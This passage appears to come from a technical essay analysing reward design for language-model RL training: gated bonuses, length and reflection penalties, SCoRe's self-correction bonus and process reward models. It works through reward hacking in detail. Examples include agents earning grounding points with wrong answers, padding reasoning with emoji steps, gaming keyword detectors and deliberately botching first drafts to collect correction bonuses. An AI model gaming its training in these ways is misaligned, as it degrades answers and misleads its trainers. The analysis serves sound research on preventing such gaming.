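Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on a ranking of this kind in *A-RSI*. They train models to answer questions about images, and use programs to generate both the questions and the correct answers. A right answer earns 1. The model earns a further λ_fmt for putting its answer in the required box, and loses λ_stop if it reaches the length limit or otherwise fails to finish with a boxed answer. The worst right response therefore scores 1 − λ_stop, and the best wrong one scores λ_fmt. Every right response scores higher than every wrong one if the two coefficients add up to less than 1, and Liu and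 colleagues confirm that theirs do.

This ranks individual attempts, but an optimal policy is the one with the best average over many attempts. Suppose a football league gives three points for a win, a fourth point for winning by three or more goals, and nothing for a draw or defeat. Any win scores more than a draw or defeat. But a cautious team that wins 60% of its matches, all narrowly, averages 1.8 points, while a reckless team that wins 50%, all by three or more goals, averages 2.0.

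The flat bonus for checking works the same way. A right answer earns 1.05 with a detected check and 1.00 without, and a wrong answer earns 0.05 or 0, so any right answer earns at least 0.95 more than any wrong one. Yet on the easy question with the strict detector, the policy that is right 92% of the time earns more on average than the one that is right 95% of the time, because it gets the bonus on every attempt.

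The ranking of single attempts is enough to protect accuracy when the model can write a right answer whenever it chooses, because the highest-scoring text is then always available and is always a right answer. A model that is unsure of the answer can choose only how to work on the question, and each way of working leads to a right answer some of the time. To compare two ways of working, we need to know how often each succeeds and the average reward for each, and we can't get either from the ranking.

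A designer who wants to protect accuracy therefore needs a stricter condition than the one Liu and colleagues state. Under their form of reward, the optimal policy can give up as much as λ_fmt + λ_stop in accuracy. A sum of 0.3 easily satisfies the ranking but could, in the worst case, lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. The worst case is unlikely here, because putting an answer in a box doesn't make it less accurate. It is more relevant to checking, which uses tokens and sometimes overturns right answers.

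Liu and colleagues do point out a different limit of the ranking, that reward can still rise among wrong answers. For each of 1,000 training questions, they built seven versions of a response, varying whether the answer was right, whether it was boxed, and how the response ended. The right answer scored above the wrong one on every question. But a wrong answer also gained reward on every question when they put it in the proper format, and again when they marked it as finishing normally. If every attempt at a question is wrong, training can use only those differences.

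Part of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' trained model seems to come from finishing within the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored an average of 4.08 points higher than the original model across eleven benchmarks. When they doubled the limit for both models, giving the original more room to finish, the lead shrank by about a fifth, to 3.25 points. Finishing within the limit still helps users who face one, and the stopping penalty was meant to produce this improvement, but it is different from reasoning better.

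Any reward that depends on correct answers needs a reliable way to recognise them. Liu and colleagues tested their answer checker with awkward responses they wrote themselves. On 110 multiple-choice questions, it accepted the correct option followed by unrelated text, and an ambiguous answer that began with the correct option. When they rescored 16,000 real responses from training with a stricter checker, only one score changed, so the model had apparently not learned to use the loophole. With a gated bonus, a response that used such a loophole would earn the bonus for its checks as well as credit for the answer.

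### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a detailed account of flat and gated rewards in one project. The system was a search agent, a language model that answers factual questions by querying a search tool, which here covered a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma had noticed that two versions of an agent could be equally accurate even if one looked things up and the other answered from memory. To encourage searching, Verma built a reward from five parts.

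| Part of the reward | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer (F1) | Adds |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similar or repeated queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Badly formed calls to the search tool | Subtracts |

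The reward was a weighted sum, so the agent could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer. At step 500 of training, its answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged over several question sets. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was at about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the responses hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

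Verma concludes that the agent had learned to earn points for its behaviour without doing the harder task of answering correctly. This is plausible under the formula, because an agent can score well on grounding with a wrong answer by searching once and copying a phrase from the passage it finds.

Verma's description of the behaviour is inconsistent. Verma writes that the agent learned to "search a lot", but the accompanying table lists about one query per question at step 1,000. One query fits the formula better, because every further search lowers the reward. Verma also writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000.

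The fall in accuracy may have other causes too. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, unlike exact match. If the reference is "1961", an agent that answers "in the spring of 1961" gets some F1 credit but fails exact match, so longer answers could account for part of the gap between the training score and the test result. Verma does not give the number of questions alongside the two averages. Elsewhere in the project, scores measured on about 36 questions per set fell by 7 to 11 points when Verma repeated the test with 500, so a fall of 7 points could be partly due to a small test. This is also one practitioner's account, and its tables list a single result for each version of the reward, with no spread across repeated runs.

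As Verma argues, changing the weights could not have solved the problem, because the agent could always earn some behaviour points without a correct answer. But the weights do limit how much correctness the agent can give up and still increase its reward. If the behaviour terms can change the reward by at most 0.02 in total, no optimal policy gives up more than 0.02 of average F1 to earn them. Smaller weights would therefore have reduced the incentive to trade correctness for behaviour points.

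### Verma's gate

Verma changed the form of the reward instead. If *F* is the F1 score and *A* is the weighted sum of the four behaviour terms, the new reward is

*F* + *F*σ(*F*)*A*, where σ(*F*) = 1/(1 + e^−*F*).

The factor in front of *A* is 0 for an answer with no overlap, so a completely wrong answer now earns nothing for being well grounded. The factor is about 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer.

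According to Verma, the agent can then no longer trade correctness for behaviour points. This again draws a conclusion about policies from individual attempts. Suppose *A* can reach 0.20 and answers are either perfect or completely wrong. A right answer with full behaviour points earns about 1.15. A policy that is right 90% of the time and always earns full behaviour points averages 1.03, while a policy that is always right and never earns any averages 1.00. The agent can therefore still gain by giving up ten percentage points of accuracy, though not by giving up all of it.

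The gate also switches off the penalties. Three of the four behaviour terms are deductions, and the gate multiplies them by zero when the answer is completely wrong. On a question the agent never gets right, it can repeat the same search up to the turn limit without losing any reward. A designer who wants to discourage wasteful searching on every question would gate the grounding reward but not the deductions.

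Verma gives two reasons for the smooth curve. First, a nearly right answer still earns some credit for good behaviour, which is a real benefit. Second, a smooth reward keeps training stable because it is differentiable. This reason is less convincing, because algorithms such as GRPO use only the reward's value for each attempt, not its slope. Verma also warns that the gate fails on tasks where F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, and recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

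Several further runs tested parts of the reward. The agent without the gate "survives but worse", in Verma's summary. This seems inconsistent with the earlier collapse of the same kind of reward, but the later runs also included Clip-Cov, a method for keeping the model's outputs varied, which may explain the difference. A gated run without Clip-Cov did not collapse either, but its accuracy swung up and down. Most of the runs that removed a single behaviour term were not finished. The one without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the one without the search cost at about step 250.

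The gated agent's absolute accuracy is unclear. Verma reports average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1% from two tests of the best version, each with 500 questions per set. The ungated agent's 26.8% before its decline falls between these figures, but differences between the tests make the comparison rough. Verma treats only the ranking of the versions as established. The case for the gate therefore depends on its position in that ranking, which seems to use a single result for each version.

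### When the answer is the only reward

The run that rewarded only F1 collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Before then, the agent sent many redundant queries that did not improve its answers. An outcome-only reward does not penalize useless searches like these, or empty checks.

Verma attributes the collapse to a lack of variety in the reward. Group-relative training relies on differences between attempts at the same question, so once all the attempts get the same score for correctness, that score provides no training signal. The attempts may still differ in grounding or in the number of searches, and those differences keep the training going.

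If all the attempts at a question are equally correct, differences in their bonuses can still teach the agent to search less or quote more, but not to be right more often. That is useful if the designer wants those behaviours for their own sake. If the bonus is only an aid to learning, it would be better to find questions on which correctness still varies.

Liu and colleagues did this by counting the questions in their training pool on which attempts received different rewards, and replacing the whole pool when that count had dropped enough or accuracy had risen enough. In their main run, the count on the original pool fell from 239 to 195 over three periods of 100 updates each, which triggered the first replacement. A comparison run that kept the old pool scored 58.35 after six periods, against 60.40 with fresh questions, and then failed its health checks and halted. Each was a single run,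 and the size of the pool changed along with its contents. The result is still some evidence that a designer can get a stalled run improving again without rewarding any new behaviour.

### Bonuses for short answers

Gating a bonus on correctness can also be tested with rewards for brevity, which encourage the opposite of checking. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths questions with several rewards. The model made a group of attempts at each question, and a length bonus ran from 1 for the shortest attempt to 0 for the longest. In the version they took from the developers of the Kimi K1.5 model, a wrong answer could also earn up to 0.5 for being short. Their own version gave the bonus only to right answers.

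The gated version still gives the model a strong reason to skip useful work. A right answer earns 2 if it is the shortest in its group and 1 if it is the longest. If, on the hard question of the invented example, direct answers are the shortest and answers with a working check are the longest, a direct answer averages 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 and one with a working check averages 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The optimal policy therefore drops the check, even though wrong answers earn nothing.

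Deng and colleagues' results fit this calculation. The figures are averages over five maths test sets, with up to 16,000 tokens per answer.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Length compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 81.2% | 102% |
| With length bonus, also for wrong answers | 76.9% | 57% |
| With length bonus, for right answers only | 77.4% | 51% |
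| The same, with a penalty for too little reflection | 82.1% | 72% |

The ungated length bonus lowered accuracy by 4.4 points compared with training on right answers alone, and gating it recovered half a point. The losses were largest on some of the easier test sets. On questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, accuracy fell from 81.8% in the original model to 69.4% with the gated bonus. On the hardest set, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it rose from 48.3% to 54.2%.

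According to Deng and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues (2025) use a milder length reward that penalises only excessive length. A model that stays below the limit then gains no reward by dropping a working check.

### A penalty for too little reflection

The last row of the table adds a behaviour payment in the form of a penalty. Deng and colleagues counted the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" in each response, treating several close together as one, and divided by the number of tokens to get a density *D*. The extra reward was

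min(0, *D*/*D*₀.₂ − 1),

where *D*₀.₂ is the density that 20% of the responses in the training data fell below, about one such word per 225 tokens. A response of 900 tokens needs four of these words to avoid any penalty. With two it loses 0.5, and with none it loses 1, as much as a right answer earns before any length bonus.

Unlike a bonus for every check, the formula has a ceiling. Once a response contains the four words, a fifth adds no reward, so there is no incentive to fill the answer with them. The penalty applies whether or not the answer is right, so the optimal policy must include the words. But the detector is crude, and four scattered uses of "but" avoid the penalty as well as four working checks do, so the policy need not include any reflection.

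The penalty seems to have helped in training. It raised accuracy from 77.4% to 82.1%, slightly above the model trained on right answers alone, with answers that were still 28% shorter than the original model's. Most of this gain recovered accuracy lost to the length bonus. With the ungated length bonus alone, the gap between reflective words on a set of primary-school problems had grown from about 105 tokens to 814. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the model planned a solution, made a mistake and never went back to check it, which is the kind of answer the penalty discourages.

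Requiring more reflection did not improve accuracy further. Deng and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, about one reflection word per 157 tokens, in runs with the ungated length bonus. Answers grew from 84% to 97% of the original length, and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%.

They also tested how much the text after the first answer affected accuracy. They used a larger language model to find the first point at which each response contained an answer, cut everything after it, and had the model state its final answer. For the original model, this removed 24% of the tokens and barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.4% to 80.6%. For the model trained with the gated length bonus and the reflection penalty, it removed 19% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.5%. Most of what the trained model wrote after reaching an answer still had little effect on accuracy, although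 the model had not filled its answers with empty reflection to avoid the penalty.

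## Bonuses for improving on a first draft

Counting reflective words doesn't measure whether the reflection improved the answer. If a program can grade the answers, a designer can avoid this problem by grading two drafts and rewarding the improvement from the first to the second, so a check that doesn't improve the answer gets no bonus. But the model writes both drafts, so it can also increase the bonus by making the first one worse.

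### Two drafts, two stages

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced a bonus of this kind as part of SCoRe, a training method from Google DeepMind. The model answers a question, receives an instruction saying that the solution might contain an error, and writes a second draft. The instruction is the same whether the first draft was right or wrong, so the model has to judge which it was. During training, a program grades both drafts, giving *r*₁ and *r*₂, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

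Without such training, revising made answers less accurate. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark right in its first draft and 41.4% in its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%. Training the model to imitate examples of good corrections made its second draft at most 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second draft improved both drafts but did not increase the gain from revising, because the model soon stopped changing its answers.

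Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its first draft or by learning to write the best possible first draft and leaving it alone. They argue that only correction carries over to new problems, where first drafts will more often be wrong, but that training does not favor it. A bonus for improving on the first draft could make training favor correction.

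The tie depends on rewarding only the second draft. If each correct draft earns a point, a model that is right twice gets 2 and a model that corrects a mistake gets 1, so answering correctly the first time is strictly better. The tie also requires that the model can learn to solve the training problems on the first try. The claim about new problems is plausible, since a model that never changes its answer can't recover from a bad first draft, but Kumar and colleagues treat it as obvious and don't test it separately.

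SCoRe has two stages. In the first, only the second draft earns reward, and a penalty proportional to the KL divergence keeps the first draft close to what the original model would have written. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Since the first draft can hardly improve, the model has to earn its reward by revising.

In the second stage, both drafts earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), with α set to 10. The bonus is 10 if the second draft corrects a wrong answer, −10 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if both drafts are right or both are wrong. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.01 on both drafts, compared with 0.1 on the first draft in the first stage.

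### What the bonus added

After both stages, the model got 60.0% of the MATH problems right in its first draft and 64.4% in its second. Most of the change in its revising came from doing less damage. It now spoiled 1.4% of the answers instead of 15.8%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. (It also had fewer wrong answers left to correct.)

Kumar and colleagues then trained versions with parts of the method removed.

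| Training | First draft | Second draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Reward for a single draft only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The second draft scored 1.8 points lower without the bonus, a difference of nine problems out of 500. The table gives one figure per version and no spread across repeated runs, so some of that difference could be chance. The result fits the argument from ties, but the model also learned to make useful revisions without the bonus, so the bonus was not the only thing that kept it from leaving its answers unchanged.

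### Failing on purpose

Adding up everything a pair of drafts can earn gives

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂.

With α at 10 this is 11*r*₂ − 9*r*₁, so a right first draft *lowers* the total by 9.

| First draft | Second draft | Grades alone | Grades plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |

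If training credits the first draft with the whole sum, the optimal policy is to get the first draft wrong on purpose. The trained model's accuracy is 60.0% on the first draft and 64.4% on the second, which gives an average return of about 1.7. If it instead wrote nonsense first and then submitted its usual first draft as the second, its average return would be 6.6. Even if this strategy's final accuracy fell to 16%, its return would still be slightly higher than the trained model's.

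This happens whenever α is above 1, and Kumar and colleagues recommend setting it there. When α is below 1, a correct first draft still adds to the total reward, so planting an error in it lowers the reward if the second draft is no better as a result.

### Why SCoRe's first drafts did not get worse

The results show no sign of planted errors. First-draft accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with and without the bonus, up from 52.6% before training. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, first-draft accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, while second-draft accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

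The likely reason is in the appendix. Kumar and colleagues write their objective as a sum over both drafts, but in all their main experiments they credited each draft only with its own immediate reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero between drafts. The first draft therefore earned only *r*₁, so the model gained nothing by deliberately making it worse.

They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again stopped correcting itself. This run says little about planted errors. The first draft's credit was

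*r*₁ + 0.8[*r*₂ + (*r*₂ − *r*₁)] = 0.2*r*₁ + 1.6*r*₂,

so a right first draft still helped. With α = 10 the same calculation gives −7*r*₁ + 8.8*r*₂, and failing on purpose would have been profitable.

The KL penalty would not have prevented the model from learning to fail its first attempt. A model that always fails incurs the smallest penalty by writing only the wrong answers that the reference model would sometimes have written, in the same proportions. On a problem that the reference model gets wrong once in a hundred tries, the divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is 0.046 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.46 at the stricter weight of 0.1, while turning "right twice" into "wrong, then right" adds 9 to the reward.

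When each draft is credited separately, *r*₁ is already fixed by the time the model writes its second draft. The second draft earns 11*r*₂ − 10*r*₁, and the model can affect only the 11*r*₂. The best second draft is therefore the one most likely to be right, as it would be without the bonus. The bonus makes the second draft's correctness count eleven times as much relative to the first draft's reward and the KL penalty, but it does not make correcting a mistake a better overall strategy than answering well at once. If the bonus helped, it did so by changing the course of training, not by breaking the tie as Kumar and colleagues intended.

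### Rewarding the first draft too

A designer who wants to credit the first draft with later rewards can repair the formula by paying α*r*₁ as soon as the first draft is finished. The model then receives α for getting from no answer to a right one, and the bonuses telescope:

α*r*₁ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = α*r*₂.

The total becomes *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α*r*₂. With α at 10, being right twice earns 12, correcting a mistake earns 11, spoiling a right answer earns 1 and being wrong twice earns 0. A deliberate error in the first draft now lowers the total by a point, whatever happens in the second. The bonus now only adds weight to the final answer, which is presumably what the designer cares about most.

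But the repair also removes the reason to prefer correction, because two right answers once again earn the most. A bonus on the whole attempt can't favour correction over a right first answer without also rewarding deliberate errors. If a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, a model that could answer correctly the first time earns more by making a deliberate error and then fixing it.

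The designer can prevent this by taking the first draft out of the model's control. The first stage of SCoRe nearly does so, since its penalty keeps the first draft close to what the original model would write and nothing rewards a wrong one. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had the model revise first drafts that the original model had written earlier. The model can't plant errors in drafts it didn't write. But such drafts are a poor substitute for its own. When the researchers trained a model by imitation on a fixed set of first drafts, it became better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own.

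### Answering a challenge

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research give the first answer credit for everything that follows it. They wanted to train models to keep a right answer when someone argues against it and to give up a wrong one. The model first answers a question. A copy of the model then argues against that answer, whether or not it is right, without seeing the reference solution. The first model judges whether the challenger's answer is correct and then gives a final answer. Training updates the model on its two answers and its verdict, but not on the challenge.

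The return is the sum of these parts:

- 1 for a right first answer.
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the challenger's answer were both wrong.
- 0.4 for a correct verdict on the challenger's answer.
- −0.5 for giving up a right first answer.
- −0.5 for ending on a wrong answer after a right challenge to a wrong first answer.

Bad formatting also carries a small penalty, and an attempt whose first answer or verdict is unreadable gets −0.75 in total. If the verdict is correct, the rewards in the main cases are as follows.

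| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |

When the challenger is wrong, a model that keeps its correct answer earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. A model that deliberately gives a wrong first answer and then corrects it earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, because the doubled reward for recovering exactly offsets the point lost on the first answer.

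When the challenger is right, planting an error lowers the reward by a full point. In training, the challenger reached the right answer on 38% of the questions where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a model that knew the answer, planted an error and always recovered would average a reward of about 2.0, which is still less than it would get by answering honestly. Honesty loses this advantage if the challenger is never right. In one comparison run, Abbasloo and Cheng replaced the challenge with a fixed paragraph of vague criticism that proposed no answer, which was always scored as a wrong challenge. A model that knows the answer then does as well by planting an error on every question as by answering honestly.

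Abbasloo and Cheng describe the exploit as degrading the first answer so that there is always something to correct, and write that it "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures for it and don't identify the reward that produced it.

One of the tested reward variants favours planted errors. It gives only 0.5 for a right first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects its own mistake. With this variant, holding a right answer earns 1.9, while recovering from a planted error after a wrong challenge earns 2.7. If the 0.3 applies only when the challenger is wrong, planting an error raises the expected reward as long as the challenger is right less than about 62% of the time. Yet the model trained this way got 70.6% of its first answers right, against 71.0% with the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single run, measured after 150 training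 steps, so the model may not have had time to find the exploit. On questions the model knew well, its challenger may also have been right too often for the exploit to work.

### The controls and the results

Abbasloo and Cheng tried to rule out the exploit in their main runs by comparing first-answer accuracy at matching points in training, and found no fall. This test is weak on its own, because a model could plant some errors while improving enough elsewhere to hide them. A comparison with a model trained on its first answer alone is more convincing, because that training gives no reward for planting errors. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the two models' first answers were about equally accurate. For Qwen3-8B, 55.6% were right with the full reward and 54.1% with the first-answer reward. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%.

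Abbasloo and Cheng also measured how often the final answer repeated the challenger's. This fell from 69% in a model that got no reward for its final answer to about 40% in the models rewarded for a correct one. Unreadable answers stayed below 2% in those models. The researchers acknowledge that a model that rejected even good challenges would pass all these checks.

When the models faced their own challenges on the nine benchmarks, the training raised final accuracy from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma-2 9B. Rewarding only the first answer gave 50.1% and 23.1%. In a separate test with 17 challengers, Qwen3-8B went from keeping 53% of its right answers against wrong challenges to keeping 89%. But it also became less likely to accept a right challenge, ending on the correct answer 53% of the time instead of 84%, so part of the change was a general tendency to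 keep its first answer. When the experimenters gave both versions of each model the same first answers and challenges, the average of the two rates still rose by about 5 points for Qwen3-8B and 17 for Gemma-2 9B, so the trained models had also become better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with their version of SCoRe, keeping α at 10 and the same two KL weights. Final accuracy under challenge was 53.2% for Qwen3-8B and 31.5% for Gemma-2 9B, higher than with first-answer training but lower than with their own method. They describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each draft gets only its own reward, as in the original SCoRe, or that the first draft also gets the second's reward in full, which would make planted errors optimal.

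The results point to separate credit, though not conclusively. First-draft accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B, in line with the other training methods. For Gemma-2 9B it rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, while the other methods reached about 37%. Around 5% of Gemma's first drafts during training were also unreadable, and an unreadable draft is an easy way to leave room for a bonus for improvement. But SCoRe doesn't reward the first draft for the first half of training, which was only 50 steps for this model, and that could explain both the smaller improvement and the bad formatting. A reward that subtracted 9 for every correct first draft should, with enough training, push first-draft accuracy below where it started.

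### Charging for reflection that changes nothing

SCoRe's bonus does not penalize a second look that changes nothing, but *M3-AD* (2026) does. The paper trains models to find defects in images of industrial products. The model first judges the product normal or defective, may then write a reflection, and gives a final judgement. The reflection earns +1 if it corrects a wrong judgement, −1 if it makes a right one wrong, and −0.5 if the judgement stays right or stays wrong.

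The paper reports that versions with only positive rewards led to redundant or ineffective reflection, and that the charge for unhelpful reflection reduced it. The calculation supports this. Suppose a right final judgement earns 1, both parts of the reward have equal weight, and an answer without reflection earns nothing from the reflection reward. If reflecting corrects a share *c* of all judgements and spoils a share *s*, it changes the expected return by

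−0.5 + 2.5*c* − 1.5*s*.

Empty reflection loses 0.5 every time. The model should reflect only when *c* is above 0.2 + 0.6*s*, that is, when it has good reason to suspect a mistake.

The penalty can also discourage useful checks. In the invented example, the working check on the hard question corrects about 18% of answers and spoils about 3%. Under this reward it would still lower the return by about 0.09, so the optimal policy would skip it.

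The model still earns a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong judgement and then correcting it (1 + 1 = 2) than by giving the right judgement without reflection (1). There are only two possible judgements, so a model that knows the right one also knows the wrong one. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each output as a whole, so rewarding the correction also reinforces the initial mistake. Before this training, the model imitates worked examples, many of which begin with a wrong judgement and then correct it. An extra point for a right initial judgement would remove the gain from planting an error.

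The experiments leave open whether this happened. Adding the reflection reward to *M3-AD*'s other two rewards, for accuracy and for consistency between reasoning and answer, raised detection accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. But detection accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.3% when the reflection reward was added to the accuracy reward alone, and from 77.9% to 75.6% when it was added to the consistency reward alone. Final judgements were more accurate than initial ones in all three industrial settings tested. Either useful reflection or planted errors would produce that gap. Comparing the initial judgements with those of a model trained without the reflection reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

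## Scores for each reasoning step

The rewards for revision depend on two or three moments in an attempt, whereas a *process reward model* scores every step. Given the question and the reasoning so far, it assigns a number to the latest step, typically a line or a short paragraph. It is trained on solutions in which people or programs have labelled each step. Developers first used such models successfully to choose among finished answers, then tried them as rewards in training, where the results were much less consistent.

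### Adding up the scores

The return is normally the sum of the rewards, so if every step scores between 0 and 1, adding a step can raise the return but never lower it. If a right answer adds 1, ten steps that score 0.9 each and end in a wrong answer get a return of 9, while three perfect steps that end in a right answer get only 4. These scores act like a bonus for every detected check, with a detector that accepts nearly anything.

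In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such a sum to train a small model on maths questions. Rewarding only right answers raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and later fell further.

The model had learned to write many very short steps. In one example, about the tenth term of a sequence, it began with lines like "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to single words and emoji. The total score was about 146. One emoji scored 0.20, and a correct answer scored 5 in these runs, so 25 such emoji added as much to the total as a correct answer.

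Gao and colleagues then edited correct solutions by hand. Adding nonsense steps at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, raised the summed score well above that of the original solution. Deducting a fixed amount per step did not solve the problem, because a step still increases the total whenever its score exceeds the deduction.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same habit as "farming" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its remedy is to deduct 0.3 when the scorer flags a loop, unless the attempt reaches the exact answer.

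Besides the weakness of summation, a model can exploit a step scorer's mistakes however the designer combines its scores. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025), which concerns models that refine a whole text over several passes, the reward from a ready-made step scorer rose steadily during training while task performance did not improve.

### Three things a score can measure

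The term "process reward model" covers scorers that measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes judging whether the current step is correct from predicting whether the solution will end in a right answer. A score can also measure how much the step changed the chance of a right answer. The table uses invented figures for a solution that starts with a 60% chance of success.

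| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sets up the right equation | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Finds and repairs the slip | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gives the right answer | 1 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 4 | 3.5 | +0.4 |

Restating the question ten more times adds 10 to the total for correctness and 6 to the total for chance of success, but nothing to the total change. A model also can't raise the total change by deliberately making an error and then fixing it, though doing so adds 1 to the total for correctness and 1.1 to the total for chance of success.

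In practice the categories overlap, because human labels are expensive and the automatic substitutes measure something else. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a model write eight completions from that point, and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. A step from which only a quarter of completions succeed passes this test 90% of the time, so a "correct" label means only that success is still possible. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* makes the same criticism of training on such estimates.

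### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, pay for the change. To measure a chance of success, they need some model to finish the solution, and they call this model the *prover*. Write *V*(*s*) for the prover's chance of reaching the right answer from the text *s*. A step turns *s* into *s′*, and since *s′* is just the old text with the step added, the step's progress is

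*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

This is a difference of potentials, so the sum over the attempt telescopes to the last value of *V* minus the first. After the final answer the prover has nothing left to write, so the last value is simply the outcome *R*, which is 1 or 0. The first value is the prover's chance given the question alone. If the designer adds progress with a weight α, the return is

*R* + α[*R* − *V*(question)] = (1 + α)*R* − α*V*(question).

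The 1999 theorem would normally require the potential to return to zero at the end. Here the potential ends at the outcome instead, but the full ranking of policies stays the same. This is because all correct attempts at a question receive the same total reward, all incorrect attempts receive the same lower total, and the difference is 1 + α on every question.

This requires the last value to be the true outcome. If it is a trained scorer's prediction instead, the scorer's errors stay in the return. With α = 5, a wrong answer that the scorer rates at 0.9 contributes 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, while a right answer rated at 0.5 contributes 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5.

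### What the algorithm credits

In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues invoke the 1999 theorem and conclude that their reward leaves the optimal policy alone. But their algorithm does not credit a step with the sum. It credits a step with

*Q*(*s*, step) + α[*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)],

where *Q* is the trained model's own chance of ending with a right answer after taking the step. The outcome counts in full, but of the progress only the step's own share counts. The objective holds the texts that the model reaches fixed at those of its previous version, so it ignores how a step changes the progress that can follow.

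Crediting a step for later progress too would barely change what the model learns. The progress from *s* onwards adds up to *R* − *V*(*s*), so the average credit would be (1 + α)*Q*(*s*, step) − α*V*(*s*). The last term is the same whichever step the model takes, so it doesn't affect how the steps compare. This leaves outcome-only training with a larger weight and perhaps less noise.

So the theorem covers the version that, on average, gives the model no new guidance, but not the version that Setlur and colleagues use, which does.

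On the hard question in the invented example, the model is right 75% of the time if it runs a working check and 60% if it answers directly. Suppose the prover is a weaker model that often makes mistakes when checking, and succeeds 50% of the time after starting a check and 60% after starting a direct answer. Checking raises the model's own chance of success by 0.15 but lowers the prover's by 0.10, which becomes 0.50 when multiplied by an α of 5. Training then pushes towards the direct answer even if the model already checks every time, so it would move the model away from the optimal policy.

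A second theorem by Setlur and colleagues fits their algorithm better. It gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the model's accuracy. The bound has two terms. One grows with how sharply the prover distinguishes between the steps the model might take. The other measures how far the prover and the model agree about which steps are good. It becomes negative when they disagree, and it would be negative in the example. The theorem concerns improvement with a suitable prover, which is a more modest claim than invariance and probably the right one for this method.

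### Choosing a prover

If the prover is the model itself, the update is the same as with outcomes alone, apart from its size. A very strong prover also helps little, because it can solve the problem from almost any starting point, even after the model has merely restated the question or made a mistake. Every step's progress is therefore close to zero. Progress is also close to zero with a very weak prover, because it fails from every starting point.

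Setlur and colleagues saw this in a toy task where a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Only provers of moderate strength helped. Training with one of them reached full accuracy in under 1,000 rounds, while training on outcomes alone took more than 10,000.

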